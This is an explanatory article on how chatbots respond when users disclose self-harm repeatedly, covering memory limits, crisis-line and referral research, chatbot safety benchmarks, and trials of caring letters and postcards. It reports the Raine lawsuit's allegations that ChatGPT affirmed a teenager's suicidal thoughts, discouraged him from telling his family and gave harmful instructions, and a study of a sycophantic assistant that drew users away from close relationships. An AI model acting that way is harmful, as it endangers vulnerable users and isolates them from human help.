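# How conversational AI should respond to self-harm disclosures that persist over long relationships

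## What happens when someone keeps telling a chatbot about self-harm?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer messages in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to produce plausible and useful replies. Most people use them for writing, coding and looking things up, but many also talk to them about how they feel, and some of those people bring up self-harm or suicide. Developers have a fairly standard response to the first mention, in which the model expresses concern, withholds dangerous information and gives the number of a crisis line. It is much less clear how the model should respond when the same person keeps returning to the subject over days and weeks, until it is a regular part of the conversation.

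Readers at risk can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom or Ireland, or look up a local service in the Find A Helpline directory.

### The terms

British clinicians and researchers use "self-harm" to mean intentional self-injury or self-poisoning, whatever the purpose. American writers often use it only for injury without any wish to die, which is more precisely called non-suicidal self-injury. A suicide attempt is self-harm with at least some intent to die. Suicidal ideation means thoughts only, ranging from a passing wish to be dead to a plan the person means to carry out.

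Self-injury without suicidal intent overlaps with suicidal behavior. People who injure themselves without wanting to die have a higher risk of a later suicide attempt, and intent is often mixed or unclear even to the person. The distinction still matters because someone who cuts to get through a bad evening needs a different conversation from someone who has chosen a date to end their life. A listener who treats both as the same emergency will misjudge at least one of them. The distinction also matters when interpreting research, since a count of people with suicidal plans is a poor guide to how many people injure themselves, and a treatment that reduces repeat self-harm may not prevent deaths.

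Persistent disclosure means telling the same system about self-harm or suicidal ideation repeatedly, within one conversation or across many.

### What a chatbot retains

A language model does not remember the user from one message to the next. Each time the user sends a message, the application gives the model the conversation so far, called the context, and the model computes its reply from that text. The context has a maximum length, which in current models is enough for a book or more. When a conversation exceeds the limit, the application drops or condenses the oldest part, so something the user said in the first week can disappear or be reduced to half a line in a summary. Text that does fit may still have too little influence on the reply. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

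A new conversation starts with an empty context unless the product has a memory feature. These features work in roughly two ways. The software may write short notes about the user (works nights, has a sister in Leeds) and add them to the context of later conversations, or it may search old conversations and copy in relevant passages. Both methods give the model more text to work from, but the model itself doesn't change during the conversation. A chatbot can therefore greet someone by name and mention their dog, yet have nothing in its context about the self-harm they disclosed in March, because the software never selected it for a note. The user can't easily see this, and could reasonably assume that the chatbot remembers the disclosure too.

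General assistants are sold as tools for tasks, while companion apps sell a continuing relationship with a character that has a stable personality and acts as a friend, partner or confidant. On Character.AI, for example, users design characters and talk to them. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes laws in California and New York that apply to companion chatbots and require their developers to have procedures for users who express suicidal ideation or self-harm, including referral to crisis services. The two kinds of product overlap in practice, since anyone can ask a general assistant to take on a name and a role, and many people confide in one without doing so.

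### How common it is

The most widely cited figure comes from OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that around 0.15% of the people active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It put the share of messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent at 0.05%. Small percentages of a very large user base are a lot of people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the first figure to the 900 million users that OpenAI cites and arrived at more than 1.35 million people a week. (NPR made that calculation in August 2026, with a percentage that was by then ten months old.)

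OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially. Rare events are hard to count because even a small error rate in the detector can greatly distort the total. Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 users (0.15%) show such indicators, and that a detector with invented error rates catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so the raw count would be more than seven times the true number.

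The estimate also misses much of persistent disclosure. It would not necessarily include a person who self-injures with no wish to die, or someone who says most nights that they would rather not wake up. Because it is a weekly snapshot, it doesn't show whether a million people each raise the subject once or a smaller group raises it every week. OpenAI gave no figure for how many people return to the subject.

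Surveys measure the broader, vaguer category of using chatbots for emotional support. Peart and colleagues collect several. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. In another, of 2,000 UK adults for the charity Mental Health UK in late 2025, 37% had used a chatbot at least occasionally to support their mental health or wellbeing, and two thirds of those had used a general-purpose assistant rather than a dedicated mental health app. Among Americans aged 12 to 21, 13.1% had asked an AI assistant for mental health advice, rising to 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21. NPR cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which 3 in 10 American adults used digital tools for mental health, but that figure includes other apps as well as chatbots. The questions differ too much for the percentages to show a trend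 or a national difference, but the results do show that this behaviour is common.

In the Mental Health UK survey, 66% of chatbot users said they had found the chatbot beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis, while 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. If the sample is representative, that 11% is about 4 in every 100 UK adults. These results are self-reported and have no comparison group, so they can't show how users would have fared without the chatbot. The survey also couldn't include anyone who had died.

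### Why people tell a machine

People turn to chatbots partly because other help is hard to get. In England, only 47.7% of people aged 16 to 74 with symptoms of a common mental health condition, such as anxiety or depression, reported receiving medication or psychological therapy. The British Medical Association put the number of people on mental health waiting lists in 2025 at 1.7 million. When Mental Health UK asked users why they had turned to a chatbot, 41% named ease of access and 24% named long waits for support.

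Another 24% said they were uncomfortable discussing their mental health with friends or family, which shorter waiting lists would not change. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that people feel unable to turn to each other because they see themselves as a burden, just as a sophisticated technology has arrived that is free, nonjudgmental and always available.

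Some experimental evidence suggests that people open up more easily when they believe no person is listening. In a study that Peart and colleagues describe, participants went through a clinical screening interview with a virtual human, an animated figure on a screen. Some believed the interviewer was fully automated, and others believed they were interacting with a person. Those who thought they were talking to a machine said they were less afraid of opening up and less worried about how they came across, and they showed sadness more strongly. But a screening interview is very different from months of conversation with a chatbot, and the study doesn't establish that the people who opened up were better off for it.

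People routinely hold things back from professionals. In 35 consultations at UK general practices, only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. Psychologists who study self-disclosure describe people moving from less personal to more personal topics as a relationship develops. A student who has used a chatbot for coursework since September may feel by January that they are developing that sort of relationship with it. Having no human listener makes it less frightening to disclose self-harm, but it also means that no human learns about it.

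### Two people who confided in ChatGPT

Sophie Rottenberg was a 29-year-old public health policy analyst who had left her job in Washington in 2024. That autumn she told her parents about poor sleep and anxiety, which they attributed to job hunting, and around Thanksgiving she used the word depression for the first time. She died by suicide in early February 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, told NPR that Rottenberg had not told her parents or closest friend how bad things were, and that her therapist did not know she was suicidal.

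Months after her death, the friend asked to see her laptop and found a record of nearly 1,800 pages, in which Rottenberg had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a human trained in assessing suicide risk, and that these tools do not provide that connection. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She may be right, but one case can't establish that, because people hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed. Rottenberg's parents decided against a lawsuit.

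Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). According to the family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made Adam psychologically dependent on it, affirmed his suicidal thoughts, steered him away from telling his family and finally gave him harmful instructions and encouragement. The suit also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were and did not end them (Fortune, 2025).

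OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

The case is still going on. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that one court handle the evidence and legal questions it shares with 12 other cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Much now depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules of product liability. The families say it is a product, and that design choices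 such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety are defects. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, also published on December 1, describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### What persistence changes

The two sides in the Raine case are describing the same long chat log. The log could contain both more than 100 referrals to help and the replies the family complains of, so someone who read only a selected page could come away with either impression. Testers usually check a chatbot's safety in a similarly narrow way, by sending a message that mentions suicide and grading the reply.

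Even a very good reply rate looks different over months. If a model answers acceptably 99 times in 100, and a person raises self-harm 200 times, the chance that every answer is acceptable is about 13%. (That treats the replies as independent, which they aren't. A model that has gone wrong once in a conversation has its own bad reply in the context from then on.)

Signs of danger may also be subtle and scattered across otherwise ordinary messages, as OpenAI wrote in May 2026. Clinicians are familiar with this problem. An expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology separated acute warning signs, such as threatening suicide or looking for the means, from a broader set, such as hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep. The acute signs call for immediate help, and the broader ones for contact with a mental health professional. Many of the broader signs are changes, which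 can only be recognised by comparison with what came before. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within 12 months of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at the final contact, though many had known risk factors such as earlier self-harm. This is a reason to distrust any judgement based on the latest exchange alone, though it doesn't show that a fuller reading of the notes would have saved them, because a great many people with the same history survive.

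The conversations may also affect the rest of the person's life. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, those assigned a deliberately sycophantic assistant, which agreed with and validated them too readily, ended up nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. If someone discloses self-harm every week, the chatbot is probably better judged by whether anybody else knows by the third month than by the wording of any one reply. It could reply kindly and accurately two hundred times, treating each disclosure as the first, and the person might still have told nobody else.

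## How much does a hotline referral achieve?

The crisis-line number is the only part of a chatbot's standard reply that could connect the user with another person. It works only if the user contacts the line and the contact helps. Researchers have studied both steps, mostly with people who had just received a single referral. Someone who has already received nine referrals is in a different position, and there is very little research on what a tenth adds.

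### Do crisis lines help the people who call?

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline in the United States is a network of independent centres that answer calls, texts and chats from people in suicidal crisis or emotional distress (GAO, 2026). Much of what researchers know about its callers comes from Madelyn Gould's group at Columbia University. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (Knysh and Pohrebniak, 2026) summarises an early study of 1,085 suicidal callers, whose sense of crisis and hopelessness fell during the call and stayed lower at follow-up. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 437 suicidal adults about two weeks after they called. Most said the call had helped (Psychiatric News, 2025).

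The content of the call may matter too. Two thirds of callers worked out a plan with the counsellor for managing later suicidal thoughts. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) reports that these callers more often said the Lifeline had stopped them from acting on such thoughts. But the plan may not explain the difference, because it is easier to make one with someone who is already calming down.

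None of these studies had a comparison group of people who didn't get through. People tend to call at their worst moment, and many would have felt somewhat better two weeks later anyway. Those who agreed to an interview may also have had better calls than those who declined.

A randomised trial would help show whether crisis lines prevent suicides, but no line can ethically leave half its callers unanswered. Many callers are also anonymous, which makes them hard to trace afterwards. Suicide is rare even among callers, so a trial would have to be very large. If 1 in 200 callers would otherwise die by suicide within a year (an invented figure), and the line prevented a fifth of those deaths, a trial would need about 70,000 callers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers can compare ways of answering, as Gould's group did when it monitored 1,507 calls to evaluate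 a training course for counsellors, but such studies can't measure the effect of answering itself because every caller gets an answer. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* found only nine studies of telephone crisis lines that met its criteria.

A JAMA study published in April 2026 examined suicide deaths across the population after the Lifeline switched to the number 988 in July 2022. By the end of 2024, there had been 4,372 fewer deaths among people aged 15 to 34 than earlier trends predicted, a difference of about 11% (HealthDay, *988 Hotline Leads to Fewer Suicides Among Young People, Study Finds*, 2026). The difference was larger in the ten states where call volumes had grown most and smaller among people over 65, who use the line less (PBS, *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths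 since launch*). There was no similar change in England, but Samaritans have answered calls there for decades, so that comparison bears on the effect of launching 988, not of having a crisis line at all. The states with the most 988 use may also have started other mental health programmes, and suicide trends already differed between states (AJMC, 2026).

Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, found a less hopeful result in the states whose crisis lines had the most room to improve. Those states answered more of their own calls after 988 launched, but suicide deaths did not detectably fall, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest short-run drop. If 988 saved lives mainly by getting more calls answered, deaths should have fallen in those states. Both studies could be right if the benefit went mostly to young people, or came from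 publicity that reached every state at once. But an estimate based on a forecast from past trends also includes the effects of anything else that changed after July 2022. For now, the evidence that callers feel better is much stronger than the evidence that the line reduces deaths.

### Does being given a number make people call?

Koko was an online service where people posted about stressful situations and other users helped them see the problem differently. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock used it to test whether a referral works better when the software also asks about the user's reluctance to follow it (*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*). In 2017, Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions. Software later flagged 1,580 of them for posts that suggested a crisis, with human moderators reviewing the doubtful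 cases. Among those who confirmed they were in crisis, about half named suicidal ideation and a fifth named self-injury.

Both versions showed a list of crisis services suited to the user's country and problem, and the control version showed nothing more. The other version also asked how likely the user was to try them, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". Everyone else saw a menu of possible reasons for not trying them, each leading to two or three sentences of reassurance or correction. The most common choice was "I just want to chat" (53.1%), followed by not wanting the police called (42.5%) and feeling that their thoughts were too intense (30.7%).

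When Koko followed up, typically about 11 hours later, 48.9% of respondents who had gone through the extra steps said they had used a service, compared with 39.8% of those who saw only the list. That is one more person using a service for every 11 or so who got the extra steps. However, only 41% of participants answered the follow-up. If none of the others used a service, the figures drop to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one more person using a service for every 23 who got the extra steps. Respondents who named the service usually named a text line, and only about 1 in 20 named a suicide hotline.

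Among respondents who had said they were unlikely to use a service, 43.3% reported using one anyway, which is a reason to give the hotline number even to someone who dismisses it. But 40.7% of respondents who had said they weren't in crisis and that the software had misjudged them also reported using one. Some may have been hiding how bad things were. Others may have answered yes after opening a link, since the question was only whether they had tried any of the resources.

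*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) describes a second randomised trial, which added a short self-guided exercise to the referral. Reported use of crisis services rose again, as summarised in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024). Both trials relied on users' own reports, and Robert Morris, a co-founder of Koko, is an author of both.

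A Dutch trial measured behaviour directly and found that answering people's specific reasons for avoiding a helpline did not lead more of them to click through to it than general advice did. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited people taking an anonymous self-test on the website of 113, the national helpline. They randomised 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and little inclination to make contact. Everyone picked a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. Half then read a reply tailored to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, and the other half read general advice. Of the 772 who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group and 35.7% of the general-advice group used the direct link to the helpline, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tailored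 group did rate themselves slightly more likely to make contact later.

The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Koko's control group saw only a list, whereas the Dutch researchers asked everyone what was stopping them and then gave everyone a choice between leaving and going to the helpline. About a third of this reluctant group chose the helpline, while normally fewer than 10% of people who take the self-test go on to the contact page. Volunteers for a study aren't typical visitors, so the comparison is loose. Still, Jaroszewski and colleagues had suspected that the question itself accounted for some of the effect, and they found no link between the reasons people explored and whether they went on to use a service. A chatbot may achieve more by asking people what is stopping them and putting the helpline one tap away than by giving a well-argued answer to their objection.

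### What does a tenth referral add?

No published trial appears to have compared repeating a referral with doing something else. The closest evidence comes from ResourceBot, an automated tool based on the first Koko trial. Coppersmith and colleagues followed 74 American adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks, sending them six short phone surveys a day. When someone reported more than minimal suicidal intent, ResourceBot offered crisis services and asked about barriers to using them, at most once a day. It went out 221 times to 36 people, who opened and answered it 87% of the time. In the follow-up surveys an hour later, nobody reported using a crisis service.

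None of the 35 people who responded to the tool used a service, but with a group this small the true rate could still be around 8%. The study also had no comparison group. In 46% of the follow-up surveys, people said they hadn't used a service because they didn't think it would help, and in 42% because they had handled things on their own. A third of the participants had called a crisis line at some point in their lives, and they rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average.

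The answers looked much the same the first time ResourceBot appeared, so repetition alone doesn't explain them, though the researchers suggest that people may have got used to messages that never changed. Many participants had apparently made up their minds about crisis lines before the study began. They still looked at the information, opening entries in the app's always-available list of services 199 times.

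Even if nobody tired of the message, later referrals would probably achieve less, because more and more of the people still receiving them would be those who don't respond to referrals. If half of users have a 30% chance of calling each time they get the number, and the other half never call, the first referral prompts 15% of users to call. After nine referrals, nearly everyone who was ever going to call has done so, and a tenth prompts only about 1% of those who remain. These percentages are invented, and people change their minds when their circumstances change, so a chatbot should keep the hotline number available. But it should treat nine unused referrals as a sign that the person may not respond to referrals.

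Some users experience a repeated referral as a brush-off. In the interview study *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, 11 of 15 users of mental health apps and online programmes said the service had given them emergency numbers. One, who had used a programme for depression for two and a half months, said the numbers had been useful on difficult nights. Another, after two years with a programme for postnatal depression, compared the referrals to boilerplate pasted into every conversation. People who liked the service tended to like the referral, and people who were frustrated with it found the referral insincere. With so few participants, the study can't show whether a poor referral makes people frustrated with the service or whether frustration with the service makes them dislike the referral. Someone who feels dismissed may also stop mentioning self-harm, leaving the chatbot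 with no disclosure to respond to.

### How often do chatbots give a usable referral?

In a study published in October 2025, the paediatrician Ryan Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers and held 75 conversations about self-harm, sexual assault or substance use with 25 popular chatbots. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that, across all three topics combined, general assistants failed to refer the teenager to an appropriate resource in about 25% of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse.

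Newer models do better than that, though the headline of an October 2026 TIME article, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), might suggest otherwise. The article reported on *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Scale AI that tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages, and clinicians finalised a checklist for each conversation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, its final reply missed at least one step the clinicians wanted for connecting the person to help. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest.

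Most responses that missed a step still offered some help, but their guidance was usually vague or incomplete. The researchers examined 200 of these failures and found that 94.5% offered some route to a human and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered nothing. Since 5.5% of 35.3% is about 2%, a model that recognised the crisis left the person without any route to help in roughly 1 conversation in 50.

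The test also graded only the last reply. In 21% of the longer conversations among those 200 failures, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the last reply. This grading rule makes some sense for a three-message conversation, but over three months it would favour a model that attached a hotline number to every message.

Dedicated apps have more basic problems. Knysh and Pohrebniak, one of whom works for a mental health app company, had three psychologists score the crisis support in six AI apps, including Wysa and Replika. The best app averaged 40 out of 65 points and the worst averaged 13. Several apps hid crisis resources behind the chat or sent users to outside pages with broken links.

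### Making a referral more useful

A referral takes little effort to give, and it can matter a great deal to someone who didn't know the hotline existed or who finally wants to use it. A chatbot should therefore give it plainly at the first disclosure and again whenever the danger seems to rise. But there is very little evidence that a referral alone is an adequate reply to a tenth disclosure.

The service has to exist where the person is and be open to them. Someone in Leeds can't use 988, and the specialised 988 service for LGBTQ+ young people in the US has closed. A model trained on older text could still recommend that closed service, so the application should supply current details. The application should also offer text or chat wherever they exist. When ResourceBot asked people whether they would rather call or text, 81 answers were for texting and 19 for calling.

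Explaining what the line is for also helps. In the Dutch trial, the most common reason for holding back was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough", and a person who self-injures without wanting to die could easily think a suicide line isn't meant for them. The chatbot can explain that 988 also takes people in emotional distress. If the person is worried about the police, the chatbot can say how often a line sends them. Koko's message put this at under 1% of cases.

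When the person comes back, the chatbot can ask whether they tried the hotline and what happened. Researchers haven't tested the effect of asking this on its own, but the answer affects which referral makes sense next. Someone who couldn't face speaking aloud might be able to text instead. Someone who called and found it useless may need a different service, or help working out what to say to a relative.

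## What have trials of letters, postcards and phone calls found?

In brief contact interventions, someone who knows about a person's crisis keeps writing or calling whether or not the person replies, whereas a hotline referral leaves it to the person to make contact. These interventions involve little or no therapy. Trials of them are the best evidence on steady, low-key attention after self-harm, but they apply to persistent disclosure only by analogy, because most participants had recently been in hospital and none was talking to a chatbot.

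### Motto's caring letters

In 1969 the San Francisco psychiatrist Jerome Motto began a study of psychiatric patients who did not want further treatment. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) describes how research staff interviewed 3,005 people admitted to nine psychiatric inpatient units for a depressive or suicidal state. Each interview took two to four hours. Thirty days after discharge, the staff checked who was still in treatment. They randomised the 843 who had refused it or dropped out, assigning 389 to receive letters and 454 to receive no further contact.

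The letters came from the person who had done the interview. They were short and asked for nothing. A typical one noted that it had been some time since the patient was at the hospital, added "we hope things are going well for you", and said a note back would be welcome. The staff typed each letter individually, never repeated the wording, and responded to anything the patient had written. They sent 24 letters over five years: monthly for four months, every two months for the next eight, and then every three months for four years.

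After two years, an estimated 1.7% of the letter group (roughly 7 people) and 3.6% of the control group (roughly 16) had died by suicide. The gap later closed. After five years, there had been 15 deaths (3.9%) in the letter group and 21 (4.6%) in the control group, and after fifteen years, 25 (6.4%) and 26 (5.7%).

The evidence for this famous result is weaker than its fame suggests. The two-year difference had a p-value of 0.043 on a one-tailed test, which checks only for an effect in the hoped-for direction. The more usual two-tailed test would have given about 0.09, which most researchers would call inconclusive. Over the full five years, the difference was not significant even on the one-tailed test. The paper also gives little detail about how the randomisation worked.

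It is also unclear why the benefit faded. Motto and Bostrom suspected that it shrank because the letters became less frequent and then stopped. But suicide risk is highest soon after discharge, so there were also fewer deaths to prevent in later years. Only a trial that continued the monthly letters for some people and tapered them for others could separate the two explanations.

Another 223 patients were not in the experiment because they had died within the first 30 days, could not be found or did not answer three enquiries. Within five years of discharge, 15.7% of them had died by suicide. The early deaths inflate that figure, but it still suggests that letters could not reach some of the people in most danger.

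Later results for letters have been less encouraging on deaths. MDedge's *What effect can caring message intervention have* reports that caring letters to US veterans were not associated with overall mortality or suicide-related events, although veterans who received them used more outpatient mental health care.

### Postcards, and how to count repeats

An Australian team in Newcastle adapted Motto's idea for people treated in hospital for self-poisoning. In Carter, Clover and colleagues' *Postcards from the EDge project*, 772 patients received standard treatment, either alone or with eight postcards over a year. The cards arrived in sealed envelopes and, unlike Motto's letters, all carried the same message. The team used a Zelen design, in which researchers randomise people before seeking their consent, partly so that the comparison group doesn't feel they have missed out.

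After one year, 15.1% of the postcard group and 17.3% of the comparison group had poisoned themselves again, a difference that chance could easily explain, but the postcard group had far fewer episodes in total (incidence rate ratio 0.55). These figures come from *ALGOS*, the protocol for a later French trial. At two years, the shares were 21.2% and 22.8%, and the rate ratio was 0.49.

The two results are consistent because the event rate is the share of people who repeat multiplied by the average number of repeats among them. If each group had 1,000 people followed for a year, the trial's percentages would mean that 173 people in the comparison group and 151 in the postcard group repeated. If those 173 people averaged three repeats each (an invented figure), they would have 519 episodes in total. With a rate ratio of 0.55, the postcard group would have about 285 episodes, or 1.9 for each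 person who repeated, compared with three in the comparison group.

The people who repeated therefore did so about 37% less often. That percentage doesn't depend on the invented figure, because it comes from dividing 0.55 by the ratio of the two shares, 0.87, which gives 0.63.

This difference matters a great deal for someone who self-harms repeatedly. A person who goes from six episodes a year to two has improved a lot, but a trial that records only whether people repeated would count them as a failure. A helper who asks only whether the person has self-harmed again would also miss the improvement.

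However, a few people with many episodes can dominate the event rate. Suppose ten people in the imaginary comparison group had 15 episodes each, making up 150 of the group's 519. If chance had put those ten people in the postcard group instead, the comparison group would have 369 episodes and the postcard group 435, and the postcards would look harmful. Following the same people for longer doesn't solve this, because an unlucky split at the start stays in the data.

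That is the main reason for caution about the Newcastle team's long follow-up. *Postcards from the EDge*, by Carter, Clover and colleagues, found that over five years the postcard group was still no less likely to have any repeat admission for self-poisoning. But its readmission rate was half that of the comparison group, and psychiatric admissions were down by a third, according to the University of Newcastle's *Postcards reduce self-poisoning events* (2013). Hospital records also miss self-harm that people deal with at home, so part of the fall could reflect fewer hospital visits rather than less self-harm.

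In New Zealand, Annette Beautrais and colleagues tested postcards with 327 people who had come to an emergency department after self-harm. They stopped the trial early, under a rule they had set in advance, because the cards seemed to be working so well. But the two groups had differed at the start, and after adjusting for this, the researchers found no difference in the share of people who repeated self-harm or in the number of repeats. The *ALGOS* protocol counts this trial as a replication of the Australian one, though the adjusted results give little support for that.

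An Iranian trial sent people treated for self-poisoning postcards with messages of support and inspiration. Over 12 months, the rate of suicide attempts was about a third lower in the postcard group (rate ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.97), according to the National Elf Service's *Wish you were here. Postcards reduced suicide in non-Western self-poisoners*. The trial found fewer attempts and less suicidal ideation, not fewer deaths, so the headline overstates the result.

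The rate of self-cutting did not change measurably (1.03, 0.76 to 1.39). Participants reported their own behaviour, and grateful recipients might have underreported it, but that would probably have lowered the figure for cutting too. Many people who tell a chatbot about self-harm cut themselves without wanting to die, and the postcard trials provide very little evidence that postcards would help them.

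The three postcard trials together recorded 373 repeat episodes over 3,086 person-years with cards and 678 over 3,214 without, a pooled rate ratio of 0.66 (0.54 to 0.80). Eleven trials of letters, cards and calls, with 8,485 participants, measured whether people repeated at all. Together they gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.74 to 1.04), which is compatible with no effect. The idea that contact makes self-harm less frequent without stopping it therefore depends on the three postcard trials. In one of them the effect disappeared after adjustment, and another relied on self-report.

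People with the longest histories of self-harm may not benefit most. Quinlivan and colleagues (2025), in *Psychosocial interventions for self-harm and suicide prevention in liaison psychiatry*, report a trial of emergency cards, which patients could use to get help from a service on demand. Among people with several earlier episodes, 52 of the 194 given a card (27%) self-harmed again, compared with 33 of the 200 not given one (17%). This result comes from one subgroup in one trial and may be due to chance. Still, unlike Motto's letters, an emergency card requires the person to ask for help, and someone who has asked many times before may have reason to expect little from it.

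### Phone calls and mixed programmes

The World Health Organization ran a trial in five low- and middle-income countries, including India and Iran. People who had attempted suicide received either usual treatment or a one-hour information session followed by nine follow-up contacts. Fewer people died by suicide in the contact group, but there were only 20 suicides among the 1,699 people in the analysis.

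With so few deaths, small errors in tracing people could affect the result. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) rates the trial at high risk of bias. Treatment as usual also varies between countries. A few visits or calls add a lot where patients normally get no aftercare, but much less where a mental health team already follows them up. When researchers pooled only the trials of brief contact from high-income countries, the odds ratio for any repeat was 0.95 (0.80 to 1.12), close to no effect.

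A 2006 French trial led by Guillaume Vaiva tested the timing of a single phone call. About 150 people got a call one month after leaving an emergency department, about 150 got one at three months, and roughly 300 got none. Homan and colleagues class the one-month call as effective and the three-month call as ineffective. The difference could mean that an early call reaches people while they are still in danger, but it could equally be luck, because testing two versions of a treatment gives two chances of a positive result.

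Vaiva's team then built AlgoS, a programme that used a set of rules to choose between crisis cards, phone calls and postcards for each patient, which was a sensible response to the earlier trials. It was tested in a large trial of nearly 1,000 people, published in 2018, and Homan and colleagues class it as ineffective.

Other trials of remote contact have had similar results. Two calls of 20 to 45 minutes did not clearly help patients in Sweden. *Employing crisis postcards with case management in Kaohsiung, Taiwan* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2013) compared 373 people who received a crisis postcard with 388 who did not, over six months. Homan and colleagues class that intervention as ineffective as well.

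They do class one small British trial as effective, but this is doubtful, and the trial shouldn't count as evidence that letters and calls reduce self-harm. Navneet Kapur and colleagues gave patients in Manchester a leaflet, phone calls and a series of letters. They published the results in 2013 as a pilot, meant to test whether such a trial was practical, and pilots are usually too small to show whether a treatment works. Adding it to the 11 trials of brief contact also raised the pooled odds ratio slightly, from 0.87 to 0.88, and the upper confidence limit from 1.04 to 1.08. A trial with a clear benefit would normally have lowered the ratio.

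### Two reviews from the same month

Roncete, Farhat and colleagues published the meta-analysis *Acute-Phase Interventions After Self-Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence* on 9 March 2026, three days before Homan and colleagues published theirs on much the same subject. Someone who read only the abstracts could conclude from Roncete and Farhat's paper that brief interventions prevent deaths but not recurrence, and from Homan's that they prevent repeat attempts but not other self-harm.

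| | Homan and colleagues | Roncete and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trials (participants) | 36 (9,552) | 60 (22,654) |
| Who took part | Adults who had attempted suicide | People seen by a health service after self-harm, with or without suicidal intent, and treated within a month |
| Treatments | Brief therapies, remote contact and combinations | Any treatment, including drugs |
| Repeat attempts | Odds ratio 0.72 (0.54 to 0.95) | Not pooled separately |
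| Repeat self-harm | Odds ratio 0.66 (0.22 to 1.97), four trials | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.53 to 1.12) for brief intervention and contact beyond 12 months, seven trials |
| Suicide deaths | Not pooled | Odds ratio 0.34 (0.15 to 0.79) for brief intervention and contact beyond 12 months, seven trials |

The two reviews found almost the same average benefit for repetition, with odds ratios of 0.72 and 0.77. The main difference is that one confidence interval is entirely below 1 and the other includes 1. If 20 in 100 people would otherwise attempt suicide again (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 0.72 would reduce that to about 15.

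Even that estimate may be too hopeful, because small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished. Homan and colleagues checked for this with trim-and-fill, a method that adds imaginary trials to balance a lopsided spread of results. It added four, and the odds ratio rose to 0.84 (0.61 to 1.15), which was no longer statistically significant. The researchers caution that the method is unreliable when trials differ as much as these do, and their other checks found no strong sign of missing studies. There is probably a modest benefit, but the existing trials don't firmly establish it.

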